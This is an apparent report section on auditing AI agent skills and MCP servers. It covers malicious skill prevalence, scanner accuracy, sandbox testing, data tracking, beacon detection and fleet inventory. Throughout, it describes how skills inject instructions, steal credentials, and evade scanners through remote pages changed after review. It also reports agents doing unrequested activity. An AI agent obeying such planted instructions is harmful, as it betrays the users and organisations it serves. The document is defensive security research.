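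The 11.9% was still a fair estimate of the risk to someone who picked a skill at random that week, but it is a poor guide to any other week, because a single group could raise it by uploading another batch and ClawHub could lower it by deleting one. The usual margins of error don't capture this uncertainty, since they are calculated as if the 341 skills were independent cases, when nearly all of them reflect one group's decision. A prevalence study would be more useful if it also reported the number of separate operators and the rate excluding the largest operator's skills.

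How researchers treat duplicates matters for the same reason. Snyk counted a malicious skill again if someone republished it under a new name or account, and one account had published more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. Holzbauer and colleagues removed copies with identical content. That would not have merged ClawHavoc's near-identical uploads, because the attackers varied the sk
ill names, which appear in SKILL.md. PromptArmor gathered about 1.95 million skills and discarded about 46% as duplicates.

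The registry has also changed since February. ClawHub had 16,755 skills when Holzbauer and colleagues collected them, and Guo and colleagues later reported more than 64,000. ClawHub also screens skills automatically now. Unit 42 found five skills that had not been blocked, but we can't tell from those five how many others got through.

All of these collections overrepresent attacks that somebody has noticed. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes a study at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that used 1,613 malicious skills from a marketplace archive, each of which some detector had already flagged. This suited a test of whether disguised skills could escape detection, but a quiet channel, with an ordinary-looking link to a page that is still clean, would have had little chance of being included.

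### Installs and victims

Install counts are even less reliable as a measure of harm. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports the 1.7 million installs of the fake Paperclip skills alongside a claim about victims, but nobody knows how many victims there were. An install harms someone only if the copy or its link is malicious and the agent carries out the harmful step. One person can also account for many installs.

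Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can also inflate download counts. They saw malicious skills with significant counts before the registry removed them.

Install counts can also be too low. Skills.sh records a skill when someone downloads it with a command-line tool that has usage reporting switched on, so it may not count users who switch reporting off. A registry's counter also excludes copies that developers paste into their own projects.

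The most important measure of a remote control channel is how many agents would receive the next order. The number of past victims is a poor guide, because thousands of agents may read a channel every day even if it has never done harm. The owner of the address can estimate the number of recipients from its server logs, and an organisation can do the same for its own machines from its network logs.

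## What can an auditor find by reading the files?

An auditor who reads a component's files without running them can find most of the paths by which an outsider could later change the agent's behaviour, but can't tell what the outsider will send. A static audit is therefore most useful as an inventory of outside references and the people who control them.

### The procedure

1. List every file in the component and everything it depends on, including whatever its dependencies bring in.
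2. Extract every reference to something outside those files.
3. For each reference, establish who controls it, whether its content can change, whether the agent obeys or runs that content, and how often.
4. Compare the access that the component requests with its stated purpose.

The list of files should include scripts, reference documents, hooks and settings as well as SKILL.md, and the same files for every dependency. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) mapped the dependencies between skills and found that about 13.4% of skills inherited a public report of malicious behaviour only through transitive dependencies. In one GitHub project, a shared collection contained copies of two known malicious skills, which any skill that depended on the collection could reach. An inherited report doesn't prove that a skill does harm, but an auditor who opened only the top skill would miss the report.

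A search for web addresses can miss other outside references, such as package names, version labels, other skills, MCP servers and network settings. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a stock-analysis skill that sent every request through a proxy, a relay server whose address was in the skill's text. Whoever ran the proxy could read the requests and alter the replies. The whole attack was one line of configuration that needed no shell command and read no local file.

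The auditor has to read the sentence or code around a reference to find out whether the agent obeys the content it fetches from there. The frequency of fetching determines how soon a change to that content takes effect, and sometimes whether the files on disk are still the ones somebody reviewed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's heartbeat also had the agent check for a new version of the skill and overwrite its saved copies of SKILL.md and HEARTBEAT.md.

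Comparing the files with the software's stated purpose keeps an auditor from condemning ordinary software. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* gives the example of clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user. A scanner blocked it for sending an API key to an outside server, but the server belonged to the service that had issued the key, and the skill logs in by sending the key there.

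### Five references in one skill

Suppose a skill called trip-expenses turns a folder of receipts into an expense report. Its files contain five outside references:

- a package for reading PDFs, pinned to one version with a hash
- a spreadsheet package at "latest", which the skill fetches on every run
- a link to the spreadsheet package's documentation, which the agent is to follow if an export fails
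- a feed of exchange rates, which a script reads on every run
- a file called policy.md on the author's website, which the agent is to fetch and follow every Monday because of a line that the skill adds to HEARTBEAT.md.

Nobody reviews new versions of any of them before the agent uses them.

| Reference | Who controls it? | Can it change? | Does the agent obey or run it? | How often? | Does it pass the three-part test? |
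|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF package | Its publisher | No, changed files would fail the hash check | Runs it | Every run | No |
| Spreadsheet package | Its publisher | Yes | Runs it | Every run | Yes |
| Documentation link | The website's owner | Yes | Obeys it | When an export fails | Yes |
| Exchange-rate feed | A data company | Yes | Depends on the script | Every run | Possibly |
| policy.md | The skill's author | Yes | Obeys it | Weekly | Yes |

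Passing the test is bad news here, because it means that the reference is a remote control channel.

The PDF package's hash covers only its own files. If the package brings in other packages without fixing their versions, each of those needs its own row.

The documentation link passes because its wording in SKILL.md requires the agent to obey the linked page. AIR's brand-landingpage skill relied on a link of this kind. If SKILL.md had listed the page only as further reading, the agent would not have been told to obey it, though it might still have opened the page and taken advice from it.

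The auditor has to open the script to tell whether the exchange-rate feed is a channel. It is one if the script passes the whole reply to the model, but not if the script extracts a number and rejects everything else.

The access the skill requests raises another question about policy.md, because an expense skill has no obvious reason to change the agent's standing instructions or to act on a Monday when nobody has asked for a report. The spreadsheet package fits the skill's purpose, but it is still a channel.

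All four problems have simple fixes. The author can pin the spreadsheet package, copy the relevant documentation into the skill, have the script accept only a number, and delete the line from HEARTBEAT.md. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend that developers make each skill self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. However, corrections to the policy or the documentation then no longer arrive automatically.

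### How scanners work

Few organisations can examine hundreds of skills this way by hand, so most will use a scanner for at least the first pass.

A rule-based scanner searches the files for known patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. Each match has a severity, and the scanner flags the skill if a match is severe enough or the total reaches a threshold. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) assembled 58,674 rules from public collections and sorted them into three severity levels. Access to a standard system folder is rated low, for example, and sending the machine's environment variables to an outsider is rated high. They treat a match as evidence for further analysis, not as a verdict.

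That caution is justified because benign skills match many of the same patterns. In the *Demystifying Detectors* tests, one rule about undeclared network access matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that two rule-based scanners wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4% of 1,500 benign skills, even with each scanner set to the threshold that worked best for it on that test.

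Rules detect attacks in code better than attacks in prose. Guo and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner, using rules alone, caught 77.3% of generated skills in which the instructions had the agent download a file for a script to execute. The scanner caught less than 21% when the attack was hidden in the written instructions.

Other scanners have a language model read the instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit the skill's purpose. *Demystifying Detectors* found that, on a set of attacks written mainly in natural language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with a language model added.

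The effect on false alarms depends on how the scanner uses the model. Cisco's scanner adds the model's findings to those from the rules and never removes any, so the model can't reduce false alarms. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has a model review all the findings and discards those the model can't confirm. With one model, this cut the share of benign skills flagged from 17.3% to 7.0%, but with another the share rose to 22.2%.

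In 64.3–90.4% of the cases where scanners with a language model missed a malicious skill, depending on the scanner, they had found the harmful part but rated it too low or dismissed it. Scanners often dismissed a finding because the skill's files contained no executable code, only instructions to get it from somewhere else. In another case, the scanner skill-vetter found project-init's session-start hook, which fetches and runs an attacker's code. It advised the user to remove the hook or check the remote code, but did not reject the skill. Both kinds of error are especially damaging in a search for remote control channels, because the harmful content is normally outside the skill's files.

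Verdicts can also change between runs. The researchers ran each scanner three times with the same settings on a set of skills from public registries. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64.3% of the skills and SkillSpector on 57.4%. A single clean result from such a scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe, and an auditor should record which model and version produced it.

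Etteib and colleagues tried to make scanning with a language model cheaper by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of text as it processes the rest. Their software divides a skill into pieces such as headings, paragraphs and code blocks. A small model reads the whole skill, the software ranks the pieces by the attention they receive, and a more capable model judges only the top five. The idea is that a planted instruction must receive attention to have any effect.

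In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the planted passage ranked among the top ten pieces 95% of the time, compared with 86% for a keyword search. It ranked first only 19% of the time, because the rest of a skill also consists of instructions.

The team then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34, less than half what it would have cost to have the same judge read each one in full. Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 (36%) as malicious. Another 80 were offensive security tools, 27 were false alarms, and 121 remained in dispute. The reported precision (the share of alerts that were correct) was 83%, which excludes the security tools and the disputed cases.

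Of the 131 malicious skills, 82 were disguised as ordinary tools, and three of those connected the agent to an outside command server or a remote tunnel. The method covers a skill's instructions but not its separate scripts. It would probably also pass a skill like trip-expenses, because the instruction to follow policy.md might rank highly and still look harmless to the judge.

### How accurate are they?

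Guo and colleagues compared twelve scanner configurations on MalSkillBench, their benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches. The last column gives recall on only the 703 malicious skills that attackers had published.

| Scanner | Recall, full benchmark | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 | Recall, published skills only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
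| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 937 | At least 92% |
| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 74.0% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 87.9% |

Sentry's full mode, which combines rules with a language model, missed only 64 malicious skills but flagged nearly a quarter of the benign ones. VirusTotal flagged almost no benign skills but missed more than three-quarters of the malicious ones.

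The ranking changes on published skills because attackers had mostly used one method. Of the 703 skills, 609 delivered malware, usually through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal, which is good at recognising known malicious files and download chains, caught 99.3% of these but only 9.1% of the 33 skills that stole credentials. The full benchmark is mostly generated skills spread across 108 combinations of attack and hiding place, and many of these skills contain no malicious file to recognise. AI-Infra-Guard did worse on the published skills, possibly because many were just a short description and the name of a fake package, which gave its model little to assess.

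The 703 also include many duplicates. *Demystifying Detectors* removed them, which left 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. VirusTotal's 87.9% therefore partly reflects recognising the same few attacks many times. An auditor should not expect new attacks to match either the mix attackers have used before or the benchmark's even spread, so both columns are worth reading.

VirusTotal's four false positives may understate how often it flags harmless skills. Guo and colleagues took their benign skills from the most downloaded ones that had passed ClawHub's screening. Holzbauer and colleagues note that this screening uses VirusTotal. In their data, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it scanned, though nobody knows how many of those were harmless.

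Results for a single scanner also vary widely between studies. Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, caught 35.6% of malicious skills on MalSkillBench. In a test by Truong-Le and colleagues, it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it caught 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of benign ones. The studies used different samples, and Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, which disadvantaged rules written for code.

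Wang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the words in skills. The best one wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the training and test skills came from the same collections. On collections not used in training, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of benign ones, apparently because it had learned to associate unfamiliar writing with malice. An organisation should therefore test a scanner on its own skills before relying on a published accuracy figure.

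None of these comparisons measures how well a scanner finds remote control channels, because the researchers labelled skills by whether they were malicious. *Demystifying Detectors* counts it as a false alarm when a scanner flags a benign skill for following downloaded rules, though that alarm may well be correct under the three-part test.

### From error rates to alerts

Malicious skills are rare in most samples, so even a modest false positive rate (the share of benign skills that a scanner flags) can produce far more false alarms than discoveries. If p is the share of skills that are malicious, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then the share of alerts that are correct is

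pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.5% of them, or 500, are malicious. With its recall of 98.4%, Sentry would find 492 of these. With its false positive rate of 23.4% (937 out of 4,000), it would also flag about 23,300 of the 99,500 benign skills. The table also includes VirusTotal and skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6, the most accurate combination in *Demystifying Detectors*, which had 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false positive rate on a different set of skills.

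| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | False alarms | Correct alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry, full mode | 492 | 8 | About 23,300 | 2% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 465 | 35 | About 6,300 | 7% |
| VirusTotal | 108 | 392 | About 100 | 52% |

At five minutes per alert, checking Sentry's results would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year. Checking VirusTotal's would take about 17 hours, but nearly four-fifths of the malicious skills would remain in the registry.

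The result depends heavily on the assumption that 0.5% of skills are malicious. If the share were 11.9%, as Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, 36% of Sentry's alerts would be correct. The number of skills scanned also matters. Someone auditing one machine with 40 benign skills could expect about nine false alarms from Sentry, few enough to check in an afternoon. A scanner with high recall is a sensible choice there, even though it would produce too many alerts for a registry to review.

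This burden already exists. In the published ClawHub audit reports collected for *Demystifying Detectors*, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. Users who see that warning on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore it.

Requiring several scanners to agree reduces false alarms but misses many real attacks. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, a rule-based scanner and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 0.69% of the whole collection. The disagreement partly reflects what each scanner examines. ClawHub's final automated review rated 206 skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of the skills the review rated suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3%. The review used the three scanners'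 results as inputs, so it can't establish which scanner was right.

A VirusTotal alert on a bundled file deserves an auditor's immediate attention, while a SkillSpector alert is more often a reason to read the instructions and check what access they need.

### Pages that change after the scan

The main limit of a file scan is that it can't check later changes to a page, which is how AIR's skill got past every scanner AIR tried. The Next Web reports that researchers have also defeated leading scanners by other means.

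A scanner can still report that the path exists, whatever the remote content is that day, as Snyk's "unverifiable dependencies" category does. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate this category as medium, below the critical ratings for prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. They advise marketplaces to hold back skills with critical findings until a person has reviewed them. A skill whose only fault was a recurring instruction file like policy.md could avoid that review, so an auditor looking for channels should filter the results by category, not severity.

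Approval of a skill's own files remains valid as long as their hashes match, but approval of a linked page covers only the version someone read. If the auditor can't remove the link or pin its content, approving the skill means continuing to trust whoever controls the address.

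## What can an auditor find only by running the component?

An auditor who runs a component can see which servers it contacts, what it sends them and whether the agent follows instructions in their replies. Reading the files can only suggest these things. But a run covers one task on one day, so a clean result is weak evidence that the component is safe.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned the files of 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP and also ran all but three of the skills. Of the 3,339 skills in which at least one method found a security risk, the file scan alone flagged 1,653, the run alone flagged 708, and both flagged 978. The methods differed most on unvetted third-party components, which the scan found in 703 skills and the run in one. An unpinned package behaves normally until someone changes it, so an auditor who runs it has no reason to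 notice it. Runs were better at finding actions that reached beyond the component itself, which they found in 730 skills, compared with 526 for the scan. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, and no outsider has evaluated it.

### A sandbox run, step by step

1. Set up an isolated machine with decoy passwords and keys.
2. Install the component and give the agent a realistic task.
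3. Record file, process and network events, and keep the agent's transcript.
4. Run the same task without the component.
5. Compare what the component did with its documentation.

The auditor usually runs the component in a container or virtual machine that holds no real accounts and can be deleted afterwards. No legitimate task needs the decoy credentials planted there, so if one of them leaves the machine, that is strong evidence of theft.

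If the sandbox blocks all network connections, the auditor will see that a skill tried to read a web page but not how the agent reacts to the content. To test the reaction, the auditor can supply a stand-in page with a harmless instruction, such as creating an empty file with a particular name. If the file appears, the agent followed the instruction, and the path meets the second condition of the three-part test.

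The test task matters because some skills do harm only when they find the right material. Lan and Xiao (2026), in *Runtime Skill Audit*, describe a file organiser that selects certain data files and sends them away for "review", which looks ordinary until the folder contains login details. Their system works out which tools and data a skill could misuse, then writes a matching task and prepares the files, memory and mock credentials it needs. If a skill depends on a service that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, a stand-in program records the skill's requests. When a run fails for technical reasons, the system repairs the setup and tries again, because a crash doesn't show that the skill is safe.

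The system caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 benign ones. Lan and Xiao count a skill as malicious even if the agent refuses the harmful step, which is sensible because another model might carry it out.

For the third step, a monitoring program records system calls, which are the requests software makes to the operating system to open a file, start a program or connect to a server. The agent's own account can't replace this record. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that an agent's report of refusing to send a password doesn't establish that the skill asked for one. Their system looks for the instruction in the skill's files before counting such a report as evidence.

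They also measured how much the recordings help. A language model given only the skills' files caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 benign ones. When it was also given evidence from the sandbox recordings, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged 5. With the results of a rule-based file scan added, it caught 68 without wrongly flagging any more benign ones.

The fourth step is necessary because agents do many things nobody asked for. *AgentSpy* (2026), which records the system calls and network traffic of an agent and every process, found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, even among tasks the agent had completed correctly. Pandey and colleagues compared only a minority of skills with runs without the skill. In those runs, the agent always used a shell and read environment variables, so neither action could count as evidence against a skill.

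Background traffic causes the same problem in ordinary malware analysis. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) describes a filter built by running 981 harmless programs in a sandbox and noting their recurring connections, such as update checks and clock synchronisation. The filter removed 88.8% of the background connections from malware recordings, along with 2.0% of the relevant ones.

In the last step, an auditor should compare kinds of action rather than exact commands, because agents rarely run commands as written. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports a test in which an agent followed the documents of 40 skills and issued 93 commands.

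In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, 3.2% of the commands the agent ran matched SKILL.md word for word, and 36.6% were of a kind that the file didn't contain at all. Most of the rest were the agent's own reworking of a documented step. It is therefore more useful to check whether a command fits the skill's purpose, such as whether a skill for expense reports has any reason to read browser passwords, than whether the command appears in SKILL.md.

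Undocumented network addresses deserve particular attention. Liu and colleagues found features missing from the public description in 115 of the 157 malicious skills they studied, and 47.2% of those features were undocumented network addresses.

### How MalSkillBench verifies an attack

Guo and colleagues built a system to verify that the malicious skills they generated for MalSkillBench worked. The model that wrote each skill also had to list the traces a successful attack would leave, such as a connection to a specific domain, access to a specific file or the execution of a specific command.

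The system installed the skill in a container with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and sent the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. For up to 360 seconds, it recorded file changes and the system calls made by the agent and every process the agent started. It then searched the recording for the declared indicators, ignoring the agent's normal traffic to its model provider.

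A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, also judged a summary of the recording. For each expected behaviour, it gave a confidence between 0 and 1 and cited the events that supported its view. A skill passed if, for at least one expected behaviour *e*,

m(e) is true, or c(e) ≥ 0.7,

where m(e) means that a declared indicator matched and c(e) is the judge's confidence. The 0.7 threshold applies only to the judge. A matched indicator is enough even if the judge has doubts, and a confident judge is enough even if no indicator matched. Two researchers checked 300 of the skills that passed and agreed with the system on all of them.

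An auditor can copy most of this method but won't have a list of expected indicators for a stranger's skill. The best replacement is a list of things that no legitimate skill of its kind should do, such as sending decoy credentials, adding startup tasks or contacting undocumented servers. The researchers knew what each skill was supposed to do, so their success rates don't measure how many unknown attacks a sandbox would catch.

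Attacks made only of written instructions were harder to verify. The typical code attack that passed left seven matching pieces of evidence in the recording, and attacks that combined code and instructions left six. For instruction-only attacks, the system had to rely on the agent's written answer. If an instruction leads the agent to recommend a different product, the harm is in the answer, and the operating system has nothing unusual to record. If an instruction leads the agent to upload a file, the upload does create a network event, but the event comes from the agent's usual program and tools.

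The judge counted an instruction attack as real if it changed the agent's behaviour or if the agent recognised and refused it. The judge's median confidence in the attacks it accepted was 0.97, though a model's confidence is a different kind of evidence from a recorded connection. Of the generated instruction attacks, 75.8% passed, compared with 94.5% of the code attacks. An auditor may therefore run a skill that contains a harmful instruction and see nothing, because the agent did not follow it on that run.

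### How SkillDetonate follows sensitive data

A recording may show that an agent opened a password file and later contacted a server, but not necessarily whether the message contained the password, especially if a program compressed or encrypted the data on the way. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a system that tries to determine this.

When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file outside the skill's folder, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the real content. It then follows the marker in three places:

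- **Files and processes.** If a process reads marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file that the process writes afterwards, and then every process that reads those files. It doesn't have to recognise the data, so compression and encryption make no difference.
- **Values inside a program.** It follows individual pieces of text through a script that encodes and sends them without saving a file.
- **The agent's context.** The model sees only the marker. If the marker turns up in a later tool call, the value must have come from the sensitive file.

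SkillDetonate raises an alert if marked data goes to a server that isn't on an approved list. It also raises one if the skill causes a write outside the permitted folders or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill writes new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent so that the recording covers them too.

The invented trip-expenses skill from the previous section would break neither of these rules by fetching policy.md, because the request contains no secret and a text file isn't a program. But the skill also adds a line to HEARTBEAT.md, which is outside its own folder. SkillDetonate would probably flag that change, and the auditor would then discover the channel from its setup rather than its traffic.

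In tests with 150 synthetic attacks, each in three versions, SkillDetonate detected 96.7%. It wrongly flagged 3 of 150 benign skills, or 2%. Without data tracking, it detected almost as many attacks, but the false positive rate rose to 16% because many benign skills both read a sensitive file and connect to a server.

On 622 real malicious skills from Guo and colleagues' collection, also in three versions each, it detected 87.3%. Ji and colleagues left out real skills whose attacks couldn't run in a single Linux sandbox. In most misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. In others, the attacker's server was gone, the attack needed an account the sandbox lacked, or the run exceeded its 15-minute limit.

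Neither detection rate measures how well SkillDetonate finds remote control channels. Ji and colleagues define a malicious skill as one whose own files contain the whole attack, so their tests don't cover a harmless page that someone changes later.

A run takes about two and a half minutes per skill. That is acceptable before an installation, but at this rate one machine would need almost four months to test the 64,000 skills on ClawHub.

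### What one run misses

If a page is still harmless on the day of the test, the agent will behave well, as it would have with AIR's brand-landingpage skill before the switch. Even then, the network log would have included AIR's domain, and an auditor who checked its owner could have found the channel.

A run also misses code that nothing triggers. Half of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined contained evidence that they could use a shell, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so. They also found a group of skills with a setup script that changes the agent's permanent configuration. No skill file mentions the script, so the agent never ran it, and only someone reading the files would find it.

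Most test runs are short, so they can miss delayed behavior. Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times with a 60-second limit, then later reviewed 413 of the skills they had not confirmed as malicious. Of these, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the limit, and another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. An unfired trigger doesn't prove malice, but the runs provided no evidence of what it would do. LiteLLM's malicious background service waited five minutes before first contacting its server, so a 60-second run would have missed that contact too.

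Auditors can partly compensate with longer runs, several different tasks and a second session after a restart. They can also move the sandbox's clock forward to trigger a weekly fetch. But the website's owner won't have written next month's version of the page yet, so the agent will still receive the current one.

### Checking the same references again

Only continued observation can reveal changes made after the test. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, notes that current systems mostly lack a way to watch for them.

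To check a web page for changes, the auditor saves the reviewed copy, fetches the page again at regular intervals and has a person read any differences. The comparison should ignore parts that change every time, such as a date or visitor counter, but a person should read any new sentence in a short instruction file like policy.md. If the agent may follow links on the page, the auditor should check the linked pages too.

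A daily check could leave a harmful version in use for almost a day, and it would miss a change that the owner reversed before the next check. A server can also send different content to different visitors. If agents' transcripts include the pages they fetched, an auditor should compare those copies with the reviewed one too, because they show what the agents received.

An MCP server often has no page to compare, but an auditor can repeat the same test requests and compare the answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProbeID* with 59 tools on 16 published servers, eleven times over eleven weeks. Their software removed timestamps and request numbers before each comparison. Seven tools gave answers that differed from their original ones, even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions. Three of the seven changed after the same versions were reinstalled, possibly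 because an unpinned dependency had changed. These results show that a tool's behaviour can change while its server's version stays the same, but they don't establish malice.

The method fails if the tool was already malicious when the auditor recorded the first answers. It also can't detect a tool that keeps giving the right answer while secretly sending a copy of the data elsewhere. It can detect a change only if the test requests reach the part that changed. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, two altered tools passed every time because none of the available requests reached the altered parts.

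### Regular contact in a traffic log

An agent that reads a page on a schedule contacts the same server at regular intervals. To look for this, an auditor lists the times at which a machine contacted each destination and measures how much the gaps between them vary.

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) explains how RITA, a traffic analysis tool, measures the regularity of a machine's connections to a destination. RITA finds the median time gap between connections for each pair of machine and destination, then calculates the median distance of the gaps from that value. One unusual gap, such as a night when the machine was off, barely affects the result. RITA converts its measurements into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more regular contact.

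Real malware can contact its command server at very regular intervals. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes an infected computer that did so about every 302 seconds, with less than a second of variation, in at least 69 sessions. Uninfected computers on the same network produced more traffic, so an analyst who started with the busiest machine would have picked the wrong one.

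Suppose that an agent runs all day on an office computer. One of its skills has it read a style guide on the author's website every four hours, the same interval as Moltbook's heartbeat. The harness also asks its vendor's server every four hours whether a new version exists. If one does, the harness displays a notice and leaves the decision to the user. This is an invented log for one day:

| Destination | Times of contact | Median gap | Median deviation |
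|---|---|---:|---:|
| Style guide website | 00:10, 04:10, 08:11, 12:10, 16:11, 20:10 | 240 min | 1 min |
| Vendor's update server | 01:32, 05:32, 09:32, 13:33, 17:32, 21:32 | 240 min | 0 min |
| Search engine | 09:02, 09:04, 09:31, 11:47, 14:20, 14:22 | 27 min | 25 min |
| Code-hosting site | 08:55, 09:40, 10:05, 13:15, 15:58, 17:10 | 72 min | 47 min |

The gaps between visits to the style guide are 240, 241, 239, 241 and 239 minutes. Their median is 240 minutes, and their median deviation from it is 1 minute. This regularity distinguishes the visits from the searches and the code-hosting traffic, which follow the user's working day.

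But the harmless update check looks the same, and is slightly more regular. Timing can't distinguish the two, because they differ in how the reply is used. The agent follows the style guide, whereas the harness only displays a version number. If the harness installed new versions automatically, the update check would also be a remote control channel, and its log entries would be the same.

The transcript is the best place to look next. It should include the style guide as a tool call with its output, but not the harness's update check. If the transcript is missing, the auditor can disable the skill for a day and see which of the two contacts stops.

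Harmless regular traffic is common. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a component for agents that contacts websites every six hours only to check that its descriptions of them are still correct. Elastic's *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence* lists scheduled updates and backups as sources of false alarms and suggests exceptions for known update servers. Such exceptions also hide any channel that runs through a vendor's server.

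The log must also be long enough to show a regular pattern. An older version of Elastic's *network beaconing framework* searched six hours of traffic by default, although users could change this. Six hours can contain at most two visits to the style guide, and the single gap between them can't show whether the visits are regular. For the trip-expenses skill, which reads policy.md every Monday, an auditor would need four weeks of logs to get four gaps. If an agent reads a page only when the user invokes a skill, as with AIR's, the visits may have no regular pattern.

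Checking destinations works even when connections don't occur at regular intervals. Unit 42 advises comparing connections with the documentation, which is more useful if the auditor also has the list of outside references from the static audit. The auditor should already know who controls each destination on that list. A destination missing from the list needs a faster response, because the address must have come from somewhere else, such as a script that assembled it during the run, a dependency nobody opened, or a page the agent had just read.

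## How can many installed copies be audited and controlled?

An organisation with hundreds of machines has to find out which agents and components run on each one before it can control them. It can then decide which versions people may install and what the agents may access. It has to update this inventory constantly, because employees and their agents keep adding components.

### Finding the agents

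Official software lists are probably incomplete. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding tools. Some of the servers were missing from the central inventory. Developers probably install far more of this software than other staff, so the figures are weak evidence about a whole company.

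Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows machines. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a package installer or an administrator's script. Every agent therefore has a possible "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI.

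To tell the two apart, Agent Detector checks which service a program is talking to, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services. Every hour, it looks for:

- programs connected to a model service, and whether they also run shell commands
- model addresses and MCP servers in configuration files
- known AI tools that someone has installed, or that Windows has a record of running.

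It blocks nothing. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice that the user has to acknowledge.

The researchers tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every harmless workload. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found each agent in most of the runs. The test was too small to predict error rates in a real company, but it exposed some blind spots.

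Many model services share their servers with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector identifies them from Windows' temporary record of the names a machine has looked up. That record kept names for only one to five minutes. About one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. If scans were independent, eight of them would miss such an agent about 4% of the time, but they may never catch an agent that runs once for a minute. The program also missed agents inside WSL 2, which runs Linux within Windows, and agents that reached a model through an unlisted relay. It read the configuration files in the user's profile but not those in project folders, where a project can declare its own MCP servers.

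An auditor looking for remote control channels also needs to know what each agent has loaded. The inventory should record the harness and its version, and every skill, plugin, MCP server and hook. For each component, it should include the source, a hash of the files, and the outside addresses found in the static audit. If a domain that a skill reads gets a new owner, the organisation can then look up which machines would receive that owner's instructions.

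### Component lists, signatures, pins and mirrors

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names the parts of a release and their versions. When someone reports a malicious package, the organisation can search its lists instead of opening every project. Other measures help to establish that the installed files are the right ones:

| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
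|---|---|---|
| Component list | Which parts its author or a scanning tool recorded | Whether the list is complete and the parts are safe |
| Signed release | The holder of a private key approved these files | Whether the holder is honest and has kept the key safe |
| Hash pinning | The files match the reviewed version, if something checks them | Whether the reviewer missed anything |
| Internal mirror | Everyone who uses it gets the copy the organisation stored | Whether that copy was safe to begin with |

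A pin has to use a commit hash, not a version label. The security blog pipebreach explains that anyone with permission to change a repository can move a label to different code, as Trivy's attacker did. A commit hash is calculated from the content of a commit (a saved state of the project), so different content has a different hash.

Signatures help only if the installer checks them. Microsoft documents a plugin marketplace whose installer checks each signature against a list of trusted keys before writing anything to disk. An organisation still has to decide whose keys to trust.

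An internal mirror is the organisation's own store of approved components. According to JFrog's *Agent Plugins Repositories*, Claude Code can use a company's JFrog repository as its plugin marketplace. A mirror also protects against losing the original. Pillar Security describes an attack lasting less than 45 minutes in which someone took over a popular GitHub repository and deleted 97 releases, along with their checksums and component lists. Anyone with a mirror would still have had copies to compare with their installed files.

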